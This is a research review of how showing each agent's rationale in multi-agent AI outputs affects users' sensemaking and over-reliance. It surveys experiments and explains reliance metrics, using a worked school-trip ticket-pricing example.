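# Showing Each Agent's Rationale in Multi-Agent AI Outputs: Effects on Sensemaking, Agency and Over-Reliance

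## Agent-level rationales and how people meet them

An agent-level rationale is a short statement of reasons that accompanies one AI agent's answer. It can appear wherever a system puts the same question to several agents and shows the user more than one reply. The replies may conflict, and then the user has to weigh them. A designer can show the answers with or without rationales. Rationales might help the user judge the answers, or they might only make every answer more persuasive, including the wrong ones.

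The OECD explainer *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes an AI agent as a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them partly on its own, using tools when its goal requires them. In current practice, an agent is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that a developer has given a task and its own instructions, role or tools. Two agents can run on the same model and differ only in their instructions. A multi-agent system combines several agents. In *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate, Collins and colleagues also count participating humans as members of the system, and note that examining each agent alone does not always reveal how the whole system behaves.

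### Panels and pipelines

One reason to use several agents is that a long job can overload a single agent, and splitting the job keeps each piece manageable. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical paper on when multi-agent systems help, cites a system that completed a million-step task without an error by cutting it into single steps. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested a more ordinary arrangement, a pipeline in which agents do different parts of one job. A planner breaks the question into ordered steps, a worker handles each step and passes a message to the next worker, and an aggregator merges the agents' outputs into one final answer.

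A developer may also want several attempts at the same question, because a language model can give different answers on different runs and models from different companies make different mistakes. Agents form a panel when they answer the same question and the user can see their answers separately. In Tran and Kiela's "ensemble" design, several workers answer the whole question independently and a judge model picks the best answer. The ensemble would be a panel if the interface displayed all the answers as well as the winner.

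Only a panel produces competing rationales. In a pipeline, one agent may explain where it found a price and the next how it added the prices up. Either explanation may be faulty, but both are steps toward the same answer. Some systems mix the designs, so the number of agents can be a misleading guide to the number of competing rationales. In another of Tran and Kiela's arrangements, four workers receive the full question, but only the two "solvers" try to answer it. A "fact extractor" lists the key facts and constraints, and a "skeptic" lists pitfalls and alternative readings. A user who saw all four outputs would see two competing rationales and some commentary.

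Microsoft offers both designs, the pipeline and the panel, in the Researcher agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on the company's blog, describes the pipeline mode, Critique, in which one model plans, searches and drafts, and a second model reviews and refines the draft before the user gets the report. In the panel mode, Council, a model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI each write a complete report on the same question, and a separate judge model adds a cover letter on where the reports agree and where they differ. According to Microsoft's help page, both reports stay available in full, and only members of an early-access programme can use Council.

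Arena, a website that ranks models by public vote, offers a simpler panel that anyone can use. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that two anonymous models answer the user's prompt, the user votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals which models they were. According to their makers' descriptions, neither product shows a short rationale separately from the answer, so any reasons appear within the answer itself.

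### Do several agents do better than one?

A system in which five agents each respond in three rounds makes about fifteen model calls, where a single agent makes one. The later calls are also longer, because each agent's input includes what its peers wrote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, measured a debate with five agents and three rounds among copies of a small open model. It used 19,571 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per question, about as many as 22 separate answers from the same model. A fair test therefore lets the single model use a similar number of tokens, for instance by asking it many times and taking the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency.

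On those terms, the advantage of using several agents often disappears. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-read nine published studies and found 474 comparisons between a multi-agent system and a baseline that either sampled one model repeatedly or matched the system on some resource. The multi-agent system did no better than the baseline in 74% of them. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the percentage describes this collection and not the field. Tran and Kiela equalised the number of tokens that models use for reasoning and tested them on questions that require chaining several facts together. A single agent matched or beat the multi-agent designs at all but the smallest token budget. They attribute this to information loss. A message between agents derives from what the sender has read, so it cannot contain more information about the right answer than that material does, and it may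 well contain less. They also expect multi-agent systems to catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long or noisy text.

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, got the opposite result on a broad multiple-choice test. With similar amounts of compute, debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 percentage points, and a design in which an aggregator combines draft answers from several "proposer" models beat it by 2.7 points. Practical advice has still moved towards using fewer agents. In October 2026, Anthropic told developers that using fewer subagents, and giving the main agent context and tools as it needs them, can improve quality while cutting cost.

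All these tests scored a machine's final output, with no human reader involved. The results make accuracy a weak reason to build a panel, but they don't show whether a person who sees several answers decides better than a person who sees one.

### A school trip with three prices

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) opens with a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children and 6 adults. The teacher reviews the agent's actions, confirms that the price it gives matches the website and fits the budget, and has it buy the tickets. At the door, the teacher faces a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call the agent's answer task-valid, because it was correct for the request as worded, but not user-valid, because it was wrong for the teacher's actual class.

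Suppose three agents price the trip instead of one. Adult tickets cost $20, and child tickets cost $12 for state residents and $18 for everyone else. Two agents answer $720 (50 × $12 + 6 × $20), and the third answers $1,020 (50 × $18 + 6 × $20). What the teacher learns from this disagreement depends on the display.

| Display | What the teacher sees |
|---|---|
| One merged answer | $720, if the aggregator goes by majority |
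| Bare outputs | $720, $720 and $1,020 |
| Answers with agent-level rationales | The three totals, each with a line or two on which child price the agent used and why |
| Full traces | Every search, web page and calculation of all three agents |
| Transcript of a debate | The agents' successive messages to one another, with any changes of answer along the way |

The merged answer hides the disagreement. The bare outputs show it, but they also make it easy to pick the most common answer, $720. A careful teacher might notice that the $300 gap is $6 for each of the 50 children and recheck the price list. But nothing on the screen suggests doing that, and a teacher in a hurry will probably assume the figure that differs is a mistake.

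Adding rationales to the same three answers lets the teacher see why they differ. The rationale for the $720 totals is "resident child rate, $12", while the third agent's is "the request does not mention residency, so the standard child rate of $18 applies". The teacher can now see that all three agents added correctly and that their totals differ only because of the child rate, which depends on where the children live. Where they live is private knowledge, meaning relevant information that the user has and the AI lacks. It may even lead the teacher to an answer that no agent gave. If 40 of the children live in the state and 10 do not, the right total is $780, which the teacher can work out from the rationales but could not have picked from the list of answers.

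More discussion among the agents could not have settled the matter, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a general result that covers the case. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $X_{\text{shared}}$ the material that every agent receives, and $X_1, \ldots, X_K$ the material that only one or another of the $K$ agents receives. Suppose the separate material carries no information about $Y$ beyond what the shared material already holds:

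$$I(Y; X_1, \ldots, X_K \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0.$$

Then, without outside feedback, the transcript of the agents' discussion adds no information about $Y$ either, however many rounds it runs. Extra rounds can help a weak model reason better about the information it has, but they cannot supply a missing fact. The three agents here share one request and one price page, and neither contains the children's addresses.

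Full traces contain everything the rationales do, and far more. Woodgate and colleagues distinguish transparency, which makes information available to an observer, from explanation, which gives the observer reasons, and warn that available information may not be usable. The teacher in the original story had looked through the agent's actions and still missed the assumption. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues make the same complaint about traces in general, since the user has to notice a choice they never thought to specify and then work out what the alternatives were.

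Designers can condense a trace, as *DiLLS* (2026) does with layered summaries of what the agents did. Five of its 12 test users mentioned that it showed them things they had not prompted the agents to output, such as the agents' assessments of their own progress. One of them discovered that the agents seemed to ignore part of the results of earlier attempts when assessing their progress. A rationale condenses the trace much further, to a sentence or two, and *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) cautions that a fluent rationale may not reflect the computation that produced the output.

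In a debate transcript, unlike a set of rationales, the agents have read one another's messages. Their reasons respond to objections, which may be useful to the teacher, but their answers may also converge. By the last message, all three agents could answer $720, and the teacher would have to scroll up several screens to find the one useful objection.

### When every rationale shares the same mistake

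The example so far favors rationales, because one agent happened to dissent and name the right issue. In a second version, the class comes from another state, so the correct total is $1,020, but all three agents answer $720. One rationale cites the aquarium's price page, another sets out the sum line by line, and the third adds that school groups usually come from nearby and so qualify for the local rate. All three read well but depend on the false assumption that the children are residents.

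Whether the teacher can catch the error depends on how the rationales are worded. If they mention the "resident rate", a teacher who knows where the children live has a chance of noticing the error, although no dissenting answer points to it. If they mention only "child tickets at $12", the teacher can't spot the error from them, because each statement matches a line on the price page and all of them omit the step that matters. The teacher can also mistake three well-written reasons for three independent checks. In this variant, the rationales could make the teacher more confident in a wrong price than three bare figures would, and so encourage over-reliance, which is following AI advice when it is wrong.

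Shared mistakes of this kind are a realistic worry when the agents are copies of one model reading the same page, and letting them confer can make the problem worse. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, five copies of a small model debated multiple-choice questions and ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of them, compared with 2.4% when the same model gave five independent answers. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, report that plain debate often does worse than a simple majority vote. Part of their remedy is to start from a more diverse pool of candidate answers, which is more likely to include a correct one. A person learning from a panel faces the same limit, because if no agent proposes $1,020, the screen won't show a rationale for it.

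The two versions of the trip lead to opposite conclusions, and only experiments with people can show which is closer to ordinary use. The cleanest experiment would keep the same agents and answers but show the rationales to only some users. Most of the research varies something else. Woodgate and colleagues observe that earlier work on explanation typically looked at one person dealing with one AI system on a single occasion. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed each of their 48 participants a single AI-generated analysis in one task and several in another. In both tasks, participants could click to see the rationale for each analytic choice. Because the experiment varied only the number of analyses on display, it cannot show how the same people would have read the same results without the rationales.

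## Over-reliance and how it is measured

If rationales make people follow a panel of agents more often, they help when the panel is right and do harm when it is wrong, so an experiment has to count the two cases separately. Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means taking good advice and keeping one's own answer when the advice is bad.

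### Trust and agreement are not reliance

Many experiments ask participants how much they trust a system, but trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. People can have one without the other. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that someone may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them, and someone else may have to rely on a system they don't much trust.

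Questionnaires predict behaviour to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants with higher scores on a trust scale followed the AI's advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425, or about 18% of the variation). Participants who used the underlying evidence more also tended to trust the system less. Lower trust ratings are therefore not necessarily a bad result for a display with rationales, since they may come from people who are checking the answers.

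Agreement is also a poor measure of reliance, because a user can reach the same answer alone. Suppose a user and an AI each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) even if the user never sees the AI's advice. In the school-trip example, a teacher who already knew that the $18 child rate applied would agree with the third agent without relying on it.

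### First answer, advice, final answer

Experimenters usually ask for each answer twice, to distinguish advice that changed a participant's answer from advice that happened to match it. The participant answers alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, with the participant as the judge. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used this method or a longer version of it, and so did *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), with panels of up to five AI advisers.

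In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked participants for a first answer before showing them the advice, because people who see the advice together with the question have less reason to think for themselves, which can inflate over-reliance. But Bo and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a first answer itself makes people think, and that many users outside the laboratory will skip that step. The results describe people who have already committed to an answer, and someone who reads the panel's advice without answering first may rely on it more.

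Only the cases in which the first answer differs from the advice show whether the participant gives way. If a question has two options, exactly one side is then right. Let $n_A$ be the number of disagreements in which the AI is right and $n_U$ the number in which the user is right. Let $s_A$ and $s_U$ be how many times, within each group, the user switches to the AI's answer. The overall switch rate is

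$$\text{switch rate} = \frac{s_A + s_U}{n_A + n_U}.$$

A high switch rate may be good or bad, depending on which answers the user gave up. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed two separate measures. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the user switched, out of those where the user began wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the user held firm, out of those where the user began right and the AI was wrong:

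$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{s_A}{n_A}, \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{n_U - s_U}{n_U}.$$

Perfectly appropriate reliance would give a value of 1 on both. Low RAIR indicates under-reliance, and low RSR indicates over-reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses these measures together with the switch rate and accuracy after initial disagreement, which is the share of disagreements that end in a correct final answer:

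$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{s_A + (n_U - s_U)}{n_A + n_U} = p \cdot \text{RAIR} + (1 - p) \cdot \text{RSR}, \qquad p = \frac{n_A}{n_A + n_U}.$$

The right-hand form shows that accuracy is an average of RAIR and RSR, weighted by how often each side is right. A gain in one can therefore offset a loss in the other.

If a question has more than two options, the user and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), which spells out RAIR and RSR case by case, leaves these disagreements out of both measures. Definitions of over-reliance also vary. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 experiments used a broader definition, under which a user over-relies by starting with a wrong answer, seeing the AI give the same answer and keeping it. RSR excludes such a user because the advice may have had no effect.

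For numerical estimates, experimenters can measure how far the user moves. The weight of advice is

$$\text{WOA} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}.$$

Someone who first guesses 600, receives the advice 800 and settles on 650 has a weight of advice of 50/200, or 0.25. A value of 0 means that the user ignored the advice, and 1 means that the user adopted it in full. The formula can give extreme values when the advice is close to the first guess. Bo and colleagues cite a user who moved from 600 to 4,480 after receiving the advice 544, which yields −69.3, and they dropped such outliers. The weight of advice also doesn't show whether the user should have followed the advice, so it needs a separate check on which estimate was closer to the truth.

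### Forty disagreements with a panel

A hypothetical example shows how accuracy and over-reliance can rise together. A user answers yes-or-no questions with help from a panel of agents. In 40 cases, the user's first answer differs from the panel's majority answer. The panel is right in 25 of these cases and the user in 15. The user works through them twice, first seeing only the agents' answers and then, with no memory of the first attempt, seeing a rationale with each answer.

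| | Bare outputs | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the panel is right | 15 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Switches when the panel is wrong | 6 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Switch rate | 0.525 | 0.75 |
| RAIR | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| RSR | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 0.60 | 0.625 |

With rationales, the user accepts five more correct answers and four more wrong ones, a net gain of one case in 40 that raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.625. But over-reliance gets much worse, because the user now abandons ten of their own correct answers instead of six. If only accuracy were reported, the rationales would look like a modest success.

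A user who accepted the panel's answer every time would also score 0.625, since the panel is right in 25 of the 40 cases. With rationales, then, the user's own judgement adds nothing to the panel's accuracy in these disagreements. The gain from rationales also depends on the panel's accuracy. If the user's RAIR and RSR in each condition stayed the same, rationales would raise the user's accuracy only where the panel was right in more than four-sevenths (about 57%) of the disagreements. With a panel that was right half the time, rationales would lower the user's accuracy from 0.60 to about 0.57.

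*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a similar result with real participants and a single AI. People who saw explanations that included examples had an RSR 1.0 to 24.6% lower than people who saw no explanation (95% confidence interval). Their RAIR was 0.3 to 32.9% higher than that of people who saw explanations based on the features behind the prediction (99% confidence interval). Both intervals are wide, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

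### Less over-reliance can just mean less reliance

Conversely, a design may make people reject wrong advice more often only because they reject all advice more often. Bo and colleagues tested for this in a randomised experiment with 400 participants. Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question before and after seeing advice written by GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. On the logic questions, the researchers made the advice right half the time.

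The control group saw the advice with an explanation of two to four sentences. A second group saw the same text with a reminder to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words to which the model had assigned low probability. For a fourth, they left out the answer, so participants had to work it out from the argument. Because the control group also saw an explanation, the experiment can show the effect of these changes but not of the explanation itself.

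To summarise each result, Bo and colleagues divide the rate at which people followed helpful advice by the rate at which they followed unhelpful advice, which is RAIR/(1 − RSR). A ratio of 1 means that people followed advice equally often whether or not it helped. (In the 40-case example, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.2 when the user sees rationales.) The logic questions gave these results:

| Advice on the logic questions | RAIR | RSR | Ratio |
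|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 |
| Answer left out | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 |

Leaving out the answer and highlighting both raised RSR significantly, so both reduced over-reliance. But RAIR appeared to fall, and neither design significantly improved the ratio. Only the reminder did (p = 0.04), and the researchers did not correct for multiple tests. Their RSR is also broader than Schemmer and colleagues', because it includes cases in which the participant and the AI gave different wrong answers. Such cases were probably common, since only 36% of first answers were correct.

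The reminder did not improve the ratio for the jars. Leaving out the answer had a clearer effect there, but participants followed less good advice as well as less bad advice. When the researchers counted any movement towards the advice as reliance, RSR rose from 0.15 to 0.43 and RAIR fell from 0.91 to 0.67. Such results depend heavily on the cut-off. In the control group, RSR was 0.15 if any movement counted, 0.39 if participants had to move more than halfway, and 0.68 if they had to adopt the advice almost completely.

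Participants also could not tell from their own confidence when they had made a wrong decision. On the logic questions, confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones. Asking users whether the rationales helped would therefore be a poor substitute for counting their errors.

### What the measures miss on a panel

RAIR and RSR are designed for one piece of advice, but a panel may offer several. Tsuchiya and Baba treat the majority answer as the advice, which is reasonable for studying conformity but hides one possible benefit of rationales. Suppose a user starts out agreeing with a mistaken majority, reads the dissenting agent's rationale and changes to the correct answer. Because the user's first answer matched the majority's, the improvement counts toward neither RAIR nor RSR. The measures also exclude the case of the teacher who used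 three rationales to work out the correct price of $780, because no agent was right and the teacher had no correct first answer to keep. To capture these benefits, researchers also need to report overall accuracy and record which agent's answer, if any, the user adopted.

RAIR, RSR and accuracy can only be calculated when the right answer is known. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) points out that many of the recommendations people seek from language models have no right answer. It proposes checking whether a model's recommendation stays the same when the model is run again, the prompt is reworded or the circumstances change. This check can show that a recommendation is fragile, but not whether a particular user was wise to follow it. If participants were choosing between two careers, an experimenter could still calculate the switch rate but would not know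 which switches were mistakes.

### One agent or several, with or without rationales

Even good measures cannot show what rationales do if the experiment compares the wrong displays. There are four to consider:

| | Bare outputs | Outputs with rationales |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | A | B |
| Several agents | C | D |

The effect of rationales on a panel's users is the difference between C (a panel without rationales) and D (a panel with them), but most studies compare other cells. The hiring experiment in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) compares A with B, because it used one AI and varied the reasoning shown. Tsuchiya and Baba compare B with D, because they varied the number of advisers and showed an explanation from every adviser. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also compare B with D.

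A developer might instead compare an old product that shows one bare answer with a new one that shows several answers and their rationales. That comparison, A with D, mixes two changes:

$$D - A = (C - A) + (D - C).$$

Suppose users make 60% of decisions correctly with the old product and 66% with the new one. If they would also have got 60% right with a bare panel, the rationales account for the whole six-point gain. If they would have got 70% right with a bare panel, the extra agents raised accuracy by ten points and the rationales lowered it by four. Without cell C, nobody can tell these cases apart.

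The effect of rationales in a single-agent study may not hold for a panel, where users can compare the rationales or be swayed by several that share a mistake. A study needs all four cells to measure how the effect differs between a single agent and a panel. The answers must also be the same in C and D, because asking a model for reasons can change its answer.

### The same verdicts with and without explanations

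No published experiment appears to have shown people the same panel of separately presented agents with and without rationales. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers queried the model about each car once with photographs, once with technical specifications and once with both. Each query included the price, and the model returned a verdict with a short explanation.

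Every participant saw the overall verdict from the combined query. Some also saw the verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, and some saw an explanation with each verdict they were shown. The four groups of 60 correspond roughly to cells A to D. The researchers generated all the advice beforehand and chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time. Three car experts supplied the right answers.

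| Display | Correct decisions | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| One verdict, explained | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| Three verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| Three verdicts, explained | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

Among people who saw three verdicts, explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 3.8 percentage points. All of the gain came from cases where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, participants rejected it in 87 of 240 cases without explanations and 85 of 240 with them. The explanations did not help people catch mistakes, but they also did not increase over-reliance as sharply as in the 40-case example.

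The evidence for both findings is weak. The 3.8-point gain passed a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more between two groups. The pooled estimate of how explanations affect the odds of rejecting wrong advice is compatible with anything from a 31% fall to a 20% rise. The gain from explanations was larger with three verdicts than with one, where it was 2.1 points, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Participants who always followed the overall verdict would have been right in 75% of cases, a higher rate than any group achieved.

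The extra verdicts had a clearer effect on over-reliance than the explanations did. When the photograph and specification verdicts agreed, showing them made people follow right advice more often (80% of the time, up from 71%) but reject wrong advice less often (25%, down from 37.5%). Agreement did not indicate accuracy in this experiment, because the overall verdict was right equally often when the two conflicted. When they conflicted, showing them had almost no effect, and explanations did not detectably help people use the conflict.

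The design of the explanations may be partly responsible. The researchers limited each photograph explanation to visible condition and each specification explanation to technical data, and they did not allow the overall explanation to reveal any conflict. A participant could read all three without learning why the verdicts differed, whereas the rationales in the school-trip example mentioned the child rate that the answers depended on. Mishra and colleagues suggest explaining the conflict itself. They also cite Reingold, Shen and Talati (2024), who found that adding each model's reasons to a simple signal of disagreement could increase over-reliance.

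Participants in the car experiment saw the verdicts as parts of one system and were given an overall verdict, so the results may not apply to a panel that leaves the choice to the user. Mishra and colleagues also did not collect participants' answers before showing them the advice, so they could not calculate RAIR or RSR. When a participant accepted a wrong verdict, the advice may have changed their mind, or they may already have held the same mistaken view.

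## What one agent's rationale does to trust and judgement

Most evidence on rationales comes from experiments with a single agent, which compare a bare answer with the same answer plus reasons (cells A and B). Researchers explain the results in two ways. On the checking account, a rationale helps when it makes an error easier to find than it would be for someone working alone. On the persuasion account, people take the presence of reasons as a sign that the agent is competent, so they agree with it more often whether or not the reasons are good.

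### Checking and persuasion

The checking account treats over-reliance as a decision about effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, assume that a user can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or simply accept it, and picks whichever seems to give the best return. A simplified version fits in one line. Let $q$ be the chance that the AI is wrong, $v$ the value of a right answer and $c$ the effort of a check that always finds and fixes the error. Checking is worthwhile if

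$$q\,v > c.$$

A rationale helps by lowering $c$. If reading it takes as much effort as doing the task, it changes nothing. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect this is why explanations failed to reduce over-reliance in many earlier experiments.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, reach a similar view from past results. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. For this purpose, they argue, it hardly matters whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it states what actually produced the answer. They compare the task to mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. They list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In five, by their reading, the explanation allowed verification, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. None of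 the other 24 showed a clear gain of that kind from explanations. However, Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were known, so hindsight may have made the difference between the two groups look clearer than it was.

The persuasion account draws on older research in which long, elaborate arguments could persuade people who did not examine them closely. Readers short of time or knowledge may judge a rationale by how fluent it is or how expert it sounds.

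Under both accounts, people shown a rationale should agree with right answers more often (higher RAIR), so an increase there would not distinguish the two. The accounts differ over wrong answers. If people use rationales to check answers, they should reject more wrong ones (higher RSR) when checking is easy, and behave as they would without a rationale when it is hard. If rationales persuade people, they should accept more wrong answers, and a confident tone should sway them even when the content stays the same.

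Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account of checking with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named one exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The drawn route made no detectable difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, which were 50 squares by 50. A written version of the route ("left, up, right") led to more over-reliance than the drawn one, and about as much as no explanation at all. This counts against the idea that any explanation persuades. Raising the bonus for each solved maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance, as the inequality predicts. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a reliable check is worth an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher bonus and 0.2 cents at the lower.

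In a small follow-up, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and the 15 participants who saw this version accepted no wrong answers. But the maze task favours the idea that explanations help by making answers easier to check, because every wrong answer came with a visible error and recognising a wall takes no special knowledge. When a language model's answer is wrong, its written reasons may not contain a visible error, and checking them may require expertise.

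### Reasons in words

*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to measure the value of written rationales, found modest benefits. The researchers asked people a question, showed them a rationale from a language model and asked again. They counted a rationale as useful if it changed the majority answer of five readers from wrong to right. 18% of rationales were useful on a set of yes-or-no trivia questions and 15% on a multiple-choice set. After reading the rationales, the majority was wrong on 35% and 55% of questions respectively. On the rest, the majority was right both before and after, so there was no error to correct.

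On the trivia set, the 18% of answers that readers corrected after seeing the rationales amounts to at least a third of their initial mistakes, because they can have started out wrong on at most 53% of questions (the 18% plus the 35% wrong at the end). Some of those corrections may have come from a second look at the question, since no group answered twice without a rationale. A rationale could also be useful without being true. One dated the start of the Harlem Renaissance to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, but still led readers to correctly conclude that the gangster Al Capone could have read its works.

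GPT-3 and two smaller models answered between 56% and 67% of the questions correctly, so many of the rationales supported wrong answers. Those figures are now dated. A more lasting finding is that a model can be good at answering and bad at explaining, because the most accurate of the three also produced the largest share of rationales after which readers answered incorrectly.

Later experiments used stronger models and harder questions. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, looked at readers who had little chance of checking. They showed high-school graduates problems from India's engineering entrance exam with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and asked whether each answer was right. Half were. Leaving aside a two-sided version that argued for and against the answer, the main results were these, with 25 people in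 each group:

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bare output | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Justification written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and justifications raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right, but their figures support a weaker claim. The rise in acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 58% amounts to about four judgements, because each group judged about 100 wrong answers. The full trace did not raise acceptance of wrong answers.

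Readers' ratings of the traces give a better reason to suspect that traces persuade without improving judgement. When readers said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of answers and judged more accurately overall (67% correct, against 56%).

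Readers did much better when a rationale let them check the AI's answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave university students ten LSAT logic questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, chosen so that six of the answers were right. Among students who saw only the answers, 62.5% of responses were correct when the AI was right and 27.5% when it was wrong. Among those who also saw a rationale, the figures were 89.2% and 47.5%. Overall accuracy was 72.5% with a rationale and 48.5% without, compared with the AI's own 60%.

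The checking account predicts this pattern, which may have appeared because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test the argument. The study was small, though, with 20 students per group and only four questions that the AI got wrong. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, which looks like a mistake, so the strength of the error-correction result is uncertain. Even with rationales, students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

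Another group of 20 saw rationales by human experts, taken from an earlier study, and did only somewhat better than the group that saw only answers (68.3% and 36.2%). Fok and Weld had listed that earlier study's logic rationales among those that did not allow verification. The contrast suggests that ease of checking depends on how the rationale is written as well as on the question.

Written rationales did not help with visual puzzles. In a separate experiment, 27 students chose the missing panel in a pattern, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, which was a written rationale for some puzzles and a heat map for others. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence on a five-point scale barely changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning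 words back into shapes takes extra effort, which would make checking harder. They also used different models for the two tasks, so the puzzles may not be the only reason.

### Sources and contradictions

A rationale can be easier to check if it comes with evidence from outside the model. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared the effects of reasons and of sources in an experiment with 308 American adults. Each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, helped by a fictional AI called Theta that was right half the time. Theta's reply included an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Because the questions had only two options, the share of correct answers follows from the rates of agreement:

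| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare output | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, as the persuasion account predicts. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

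Participants seemed unable to tell a good explanation from a bad one. They rated how well the reply justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 when the explanation supported a right answer and 5.51 when it supported a wrong one. Explanations also made them less likely to ask follow-up questions about wrong answers. Only 28% wrote one when the wrong answer came with an explanation, compared with 65% when it came without.

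Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who had clicked gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open any. Part of that gap may be due to other differences between people who click and people who don't. People may be more likely to read evidence on the page itself, since 64% of participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* opened both of the evidence passages supplied with every claim. But evidence can change attitudes without changing behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links each claim in an answer about academic papers to its supporting evidence. The 26 people who tested it trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on the model did not change detectably.

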